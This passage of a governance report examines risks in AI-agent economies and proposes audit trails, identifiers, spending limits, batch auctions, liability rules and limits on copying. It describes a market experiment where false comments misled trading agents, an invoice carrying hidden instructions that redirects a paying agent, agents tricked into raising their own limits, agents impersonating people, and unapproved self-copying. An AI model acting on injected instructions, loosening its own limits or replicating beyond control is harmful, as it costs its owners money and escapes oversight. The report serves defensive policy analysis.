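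Acting alike can sometimes help. Ross and colleagues also simulated single-asset markets where language models traded alongside random traders. When the models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as their share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With more agents, the price became less accurate, and in markets with no random traders the average error reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

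The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so this was closer to an attack than to ordinary bad news. All the agents in each market used the same language model, and the researchers ran each condition three times. A mixed market might have done better if some models had ignored the comments. But an attacker who can show every agent the same false story could make them all sell at once without owning any of them or trading with them.

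## Monitoring and regulating agent economies

A trading agent that falls for false comments can look faultless in a test that uses ordinary news. A test of one agent also can't show how many others run on the same model and read the same comments.

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on managing risk in connected AI systems, describes a similar problem with errors. When one agent's output gets worse, every agent that uses it can pass the error on, and the harm may appear several steps away. Suppose a forecasting agent begins to overestimate demand by 20%. An ordering agent that correctly turns forecasts into orders will buy too much but still pass any test that supplies accurate forecasts.

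Who can fix such a problem depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A company that runs every agent in a system can inspect or stop any of them. In a shared marketplace, several companies follow common rules, but each controls only its own agents. On the open internet, nobody is in charge. Exploitation between strangers is most likely there, and an individual company can do least about it.

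To find chains of exploitation or dependence in an agent economy, an investigator would need records of who paid, copied or relied on whom.

### An audit trail for the stock market

The closest existing model is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders for American shares and options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, proposed it 20 days after the flash crash of May 2010. The exchanges reported that it was complete in July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), it works like this:

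1. A broker that receives an order reports it to the database.
2. Every broker or exchange that passes on, changes, cancels or carries out the order reports that too.
3. The database links these reports into a history of the order.
4. A customer code lets regulators follow one customer across brokers and exchanges.

An older reporting system, still running, covers only completed trades. Regulators need records of changed and cancelled orders to investigate spoofing, in which a trader misleads others with orders they plan to cancel.

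The customer code doesn't reveal a name. Since January 2026 the database has not had to hold customers' names, addresses or years of birth, so a regulator has to ask the broker who is behind a code. Traders must also register with the SEC as large traders if they trade at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month.

In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $56 million a year. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. Much of the increase came from higher trading volumes. The system recorded 154 trillion events in 2024, so a $248 million budget works out to about $1.60 per million events. At that rate, storing the 110 million x402 payments that Visa counted would cost less than $200. A small system would cost more per payment, but the main expense would probably be finding out who was behind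 each payment.

Even this system doesn't cover futures, where the flash crash began. Timing is another weakness. In November 2026 the SEC proposed that firms keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). That is more than 600 times the average gap between the first winner and the first loser in the London races, so comparing different firms' logs could not show who won a race, though an exchange's own log can.

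### Identifying agents and their owners

An audit trail for agents would need something like the customer code, because one owner can run many agents. *AgentValve* (2026) traced payments among owners of registered agents on Ethereum. Of 9,163 owners, 1,055 had exchanged money with another owner, in 12,527 transactions worth 169 ether. About 58% of those 1,055 controlled more than one agent, so a regulator who counted agents would overestimate the number of independent competitors.

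About 87% of the payments repeated an earlier one between the same payer and recipient. These could come from regular customers, or from one person moving money between two addresses. The data also leave out payments from customers who own no agents, so they can't provide the income shares needed to calculate trophic levels.

Several researchers have proposed identifiers for agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give one to each running instance, just as every Boeing 747 has its own number as well as a model name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests also linking the identifier to a person or company that can be held responsible. This would work like a licence plate, which everyone can read but only some people may use to look up the driver. If an agent divided a harmful task among subagents, their identifiers could be used to trace the task back to that agent.

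Some of the technology for identifying agents already exists. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, on managing the risks of agents, cites the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which adds a cryptographic signature to each web request so that the receiving site can check where it came from. Short-lived agents are harder to identify, because a system may create, copy and delete them too quickly for permanent credentials to be practical.

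An identifier shows who an agent is but not whether it is honest. A certificate could add that information, but certification can fail. The company TRUSTe claimed to check websites' privacy policies but often did not. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites evidence that websites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without a certificate. A certificate that is easy to get may attract the sellers who most need to look honest.

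Identifiers and logs also reduce privacy. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that if agents do much of what people now do for themselves, a record of the agents' activity is in effect a record of the people they act for. They recommend giving each investigator as little access as the task requires, such as summary statistics for most purposes and named records only when there is a compelling need. Investigators may still need logs that outlast the agent, because some harms take a long time to appear, but some businesses choose model providers that promise to keep no logs.

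The same dispute surrounds the stock market's audit trail. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, on people's right to "participate in the market unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". Leaked logs could also help thieves by showing which agents hold the most money and which websites they trust. The thief who baited JaredFromSubway could study the bot's past trades because they were public on the blockchain.

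### What the records could measure

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools available to agents, proposes measures specifically for payments: agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated their activity is in particular markets or periods, how closely their actions are correlated, and early signs of stress in the payment system.

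The table includes two of those measures and adds others that follow from the models and cases described so far.

| Measure | Records needed | What a rise could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of transactions | Identifiers on payments | Trouble among agents will affect more people |
| Share of agents' income that comes from other agents | Payers and recipients, including outside customers | Longer chains, through trade or exploitation |
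| Correlation between agents' decisions | Logs with accurate times | More agents will make the same mistake together |
| Share of agents that need the largest supplier | Contracts or usage records | One outage will stop more agents |
| Refunds and complaints per thousand payments | Payment companies' records | More exploitation, or better reporting |
| Copies that agents make without approval | Records of descent | Selection is escaping owners' control |

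No single measure identifies exploitation. If agents earn more of their income from other agents, the cause may simply be more subcontracting. A regulator would have more reason to worry if refunds and complaints rose at the same time, particularly if they involved the same sellers.

*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025) recommends setting risk thresholds in advance, so that crossing one triggers a prompt response. Nobody yet knows where to set these thresholds for most of these measures. A market where agents make 40% of payments could be safer than one where they make 5%, if the agents in the first market are varied and have small spending limits.

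### Batches instead of races

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a market design that would remove most of the reward for speed. An exchange would collect orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price, instead of processing them one at a time.

In the earlier race for a stale quote, nine fast firms tried to buy a share worth $100.05 that a market maker was still offering at $100.01. With batches, the market maker's cancellation would usually arrive before the batch closed, so none of the nine would get the share. If news arrives at a random moment in a tenth-of-a-second batch, a lead of 79 microseconds matters less than 0.1% of the time. Even if the cancellation came too late, the nine firms would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards $100.05.

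Ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by about 17%, according to an estimate based on records of continuous trading rather than a trial of batch trading. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until 2020, so a large market can work this way. The delay would cost ordinary investors almost nothing, but exchanges that sell speed would lose income. An exchange that switched alone might also lose business to rivals that kept trading continuously.

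Batches need a single price to prevent sandwich attacks. On Ethereum, trades in the same block can have different prices, which lets a sandwich bot profit. If every trade in a block had the same price, a bot that bought and sold in one block would gain nothing. It could still profit by buying in one block and selling in the next, as most sandwich bots on Solana already do.

The idea could also help in marketplaces where agents buy services. The shopping agents in Microsoft's simulated market usually took the first offer they received. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and then show them in random order, so sellers would gain nothing by answering first. The agents might still pick the offer at the top of the list, but a fast dishonest seller would be there no more often than any other seller.

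### Pauses and spending limits

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. Supporters usually cite the flash crash, in which the futures price began to recover after a five-second pause. China's circuit breaker, introduced in January 2016, paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators suspended the rule. Traders may have rushed to sell before the pause, although prices might have fallen anyway.

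Pausing trading in an agent marketplace could give people time to find out why agents were all buying or selling at once. It would also stop honest agents from making urgent trades, and some would move to another marketplace, where the same problem could occur. When trading resumed, queued orders could arrive all at once, as delayed emails did after the Outlook failure.

Spending limits cap the loss from each agent. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents, mentions Mastercard Agent Pay, which issues payment credentials that work only within limits the user has authorised. The limit has to be outside the agent's control, because someone who tricks an agent into paying may also trick it into raising its own limit.

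Financial regulators have long required something similar. Since 2011, American brokers have had to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule did not stop a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital from losing more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012. The SEC found Knight's controls inadequate and fined it $12 million.

Spending limits on individual agents are weak protection against shared flaws. Suppose 10,000 identical agents each hold $2,000 and can spend at most $100 a day. A thief who fools them all can still take $1 million of their $20 million on the first day. A payment company could reduce the loss further by holding payments to any new recipient that suddenly receives money from hundreds of agents. This would delay payments to honest sellers who suddenly became popular, and a thief could avoid it by using many accounts unless the company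 checked who owned them.

### Pressure on suppliers

Suppliers can cut off exploiters that regulators can't reach directly. The best evidence comes from the banks that handled spammers' card payments. Pressure on these banks worked as long as someone kept making test purchases and complaining.

Computing companies could play a similar role for agents, including those that users build from downloaded models. Chan and colleagues suggest that if a cloud company notices a very large deployment of agents, it could ask the customer for proof of identifiers and logs. Websites and other services could also refuse requests from agents without identifiers.

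This makes exploitation less profitable by raising its cost. If the fake-invoice parasite lost access to its cloud provider and the best alternative cost twice as much, it would need twice as many attempts a day to break even. The higher cost alone is unlikely to stop the parasite, but it might if victims also became better at spotting fake invoices.

Parasites could move to their owners' computers, to hijacked devices or to less careful suppliers abroad. An agent refused by a website's agent interface could use the ordinary pages and pretend to be a person. Suppliers would also mistakenly cut off some honest customers. Chan and colleagues warn that because a few companies provide most cloud computing, having them watch their customers would amount to watching much of society.

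A supplier's income can also weaken its efforts to stop parasites. A cloud company earns as much from a parasite as from an honest agent that uses the same amount of computing, so it may need a legal duty or a risk to its reputation before it will give up that revenue.

### Limits on copying

Rana and Singh propose assessing whether an agent could become part of an evolving population. Besides replication, variation, inheritance and differing success, they would check a fifth property, access to the outside world through browsers, cloud accounts, robots or an institution's systems. They then recommend these conditions for release:

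- Agents may not acquire cloud computing on their own.
- Agents may not deploy themselves without supervision.
- Each variant must have a digital signature, and it must be possible to revoke it.
- Agents must run in sandboxes.
- Someone independent must log high-risk uses of tools.
- Developers must show in tests planned beforehand that they can still shut the agent down in unfamiliar conditions.

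Rana and Singh call these operational thresholds, but most are bans or requirements without numerical limits. That makes some of them easy to check. For example, an auditor can find out whether an agent has permission to rent a server without having to estimate how many copies it might make.

Crawley and Tanaka describe a risk that such checks could miss. In their model, agents that work together get better at acquiring resources as their numbers grow. A population can therefore shrink if it is below a critical size and grow rapidly if it is above it, even if no individual agent improves.

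Suppose that 10% of a population of agents shuts down each day, and that each agent's daily chance of adding another is 0.1% multiplied by the number of agents. With 20 agents, each has a 2% chance, so the population shrinks by 8% a day. With 200 agents, each has a 20% chance, so the population grows by 10% a day. The critical size is 100 agents. A developer who tested only 20 agents would wrongly conclude that larger populations would also die out.

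Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend releasing agents in gradually larger numbers, testing the group at each stage and estimating the critical size before reaching it. This would slow honest businesses that want to add thousands of agents at once. It also works only if the developer controls how many agents run, and developers don't have that control over models that anyone can download.

There is no evidence yet that either proposal works, and limits on unsupervised copying would not prevent harmful selection where people approve every copy, as they did in the simulated market that did not penalize wrong answers. Checking answers in that market and paying only for correct ones would have addressed the cause more directly.

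### Making owners pay

Liability can make exploitation unprofitable even if it doesn't stop individual attempts. Suppose a parasite gains $20 from each theft, and victims can trace one theft in 20 to the parasite's owner. If the owner only has to return the $20, theft is still profitable, because the expected cost is $1 per theft. The owner would have to pay at least $400 per traced theft to remove the profit. If identifiers let victims trace half of the thefts, $40 would be enough.

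Liability also gives owners a reason to find out how their agents earn money, including through any harmful habits that selection has spread. But owners of honest agents would have to pay for supervision or insurance, and owners of dishonest ones could avoid paying damages by operating through companies with no assets. Chan and colleagues suggest that courts could reduce the liability of users who followed recognised rules on identifiers and logs, which would reward careful owners.

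It can also be unclear who should bear the loss when someone deceives an agent. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, considers a small business whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A thief sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them.

British law offers two possible routes to a refund. Banks must refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, but customers can consent in advance, and the bank can argue that the owner did so by giving the agent permission to pay invoices. Since October 2024, payment companies have also had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses that a fraudster has tricked into making a transfer. That rule refers to deceiving a "consumer", and it isn't clear whether deceiving the consumer's software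 counts.

One solution would be to define consent more narrowly. A customer who lets an agent pay existing suppliers at verified accounts has not obviously agreed to payments to a stranger's account. Requiring banks to refund those payments would give them a strong reason to check new account details, while leaving the loss with customers would give them a reason to restrict their agents. Who bears the loss should depend partly on who can prevent the fraud more cheaply, which for changed bank details is probably the bank.

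### Separate channels for agents

A service can also deal with agents separately from people, an arrangement that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls an agent channel. If malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, the service could close the channel while people continued to use the ordinary website. The service could also use separate transaction records to measure how much of its business came from agents.

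This barrier protects less than a sandbox economy with its own currency would, because an agent could still lose its principal's dollars. Payment companies already isolate the systems that hold card data, which suggests separation is practical, but those companies control both sides of the barrier. An online shop can't force an agent to use the entrance meant for agents. It could offer faster service or higher request limits there, but an agent might still write an ordinary program to visit the main site, and that program's traffic would look like any other software's.

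### What the law required by December 2026

The proposals above are a mixture of existing duties, pending rules and ideas that nobody has to follow.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law | Requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically |
| UK rules on unauthorised payments | Law | Require refunds if the customer didn't consent |
| UK rules on fraudulent transfers | Binding since October 2024 | Require reimbursement of eligible victims |
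| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Law | Requires reports on orders for shares and options |
| SEC takeover of the audit trail | Proposed, with comments due by 25 January 2027 | Would replace industry control and funding |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Voluntary | Gives guidance on limits, identity and human responsibility |
| US standards work on agents | Under way | Develops standards for identity, security and testing |
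| China's 2026 implementation guide | Government guidance | Calls for a central register of agents |
| Singapore Consensus companion report | Expert report | Describes good practice |

The EU AI Act's duties take effect in stages, and its logging requirement, Article 12, applies only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that only buys data probably isn't. Article 12 would therefore leave many commercial agents without a legal duty to keep logs.

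The American standards body NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026). Singapore had launched a voluntary framework a month earlier, and the same source notes that organisations remain legally responsible for their agents whether or not they follow it.

Rules for groups of agents are the least developed. The Singapore Consensus companion report recommends testing for harmful behaviour that appears only when agents interact, even if each agent has passed tests individually. It also recommends limiting how far a failure can spread. For example, Anthropic's service for running agents restricts how many agents can operate in one session and how far they can pass tasks on to others. Testing agents from different companies together is harder because each company may want to keep its system secret.

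### Would new rules help?

The strongest case for new rules is for better records and limits on shared risks. Fraud, competition and market-abuse laws arguably cover most of the harm already. Theft is still a crime if an agent commits it, and a company can't escape a contract simply by blaming its software. This is a good argument against writing a new offence for every kind of agent. But existing laws are hard to enforce if nobody can find the agent's owner, and some harms may not break them at all. The trading algorithms that learned to hold back had no agreement for investigators to find, and a thousand operators who independently choose the same flawed model may each have acted legally and sensibly.

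Another objection is that removing exploiters can damage the market. In the 1960s the ecologist Robert Paine removed starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State. Mussels, which the starfish had eaten, crowded out other species, and the number of species fell from 15 to 8. Similarly, if a regulator banned every bot that profits from stale prices, it would also ban the arbitrage bots that bring prices on different exchanges back into line.

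Regulators can reduce this danger by changing the conditions that make an activity profitable instead of banning a type of trader. Batch auctions would leave firms free to correct prices while reducing the gains from being a few microseconds faster. Regulators can also try a rule on part of a market first. In 2016 American regulators tested larger price steps on 1,200 stocks and compared them with similar stocks that kept the old rules. A similar trial on agent marketplaces would show regulators what everyone earns when a form of exploitation becomes harder, which they can't learn from payment records. But the results could mislead them if exploiters moved to marketplaces outside the trial.

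Registers and certificates may also protect large companies from competition. Suppose registration costs each owner $1,000 a year. Someone whose only agent makes a profit of $1 a day can't afford it, while a company with 10,000 such agents pays 10 cents for each. Chan and colleagues fear that if important services accept only agents from certified companies, users will have to accept those companies' terms, including intrusive monitoring.

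Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, automatically issues free certificates to websites that use encrypted connections, and a similar service could keep entry cheap by issuing free identifiers to agents. This would help small owners, but it would also let a fraudster obtain thousands of identifiers at no cost, so the service would need some way to link each identifier to a person. Regulators could instead require registration only above a certain volume of payments, much as the SEC does for large traders. The threshold would have to apply to each owner's total, or a large operator could avoid it by dividing its money among many small agents.
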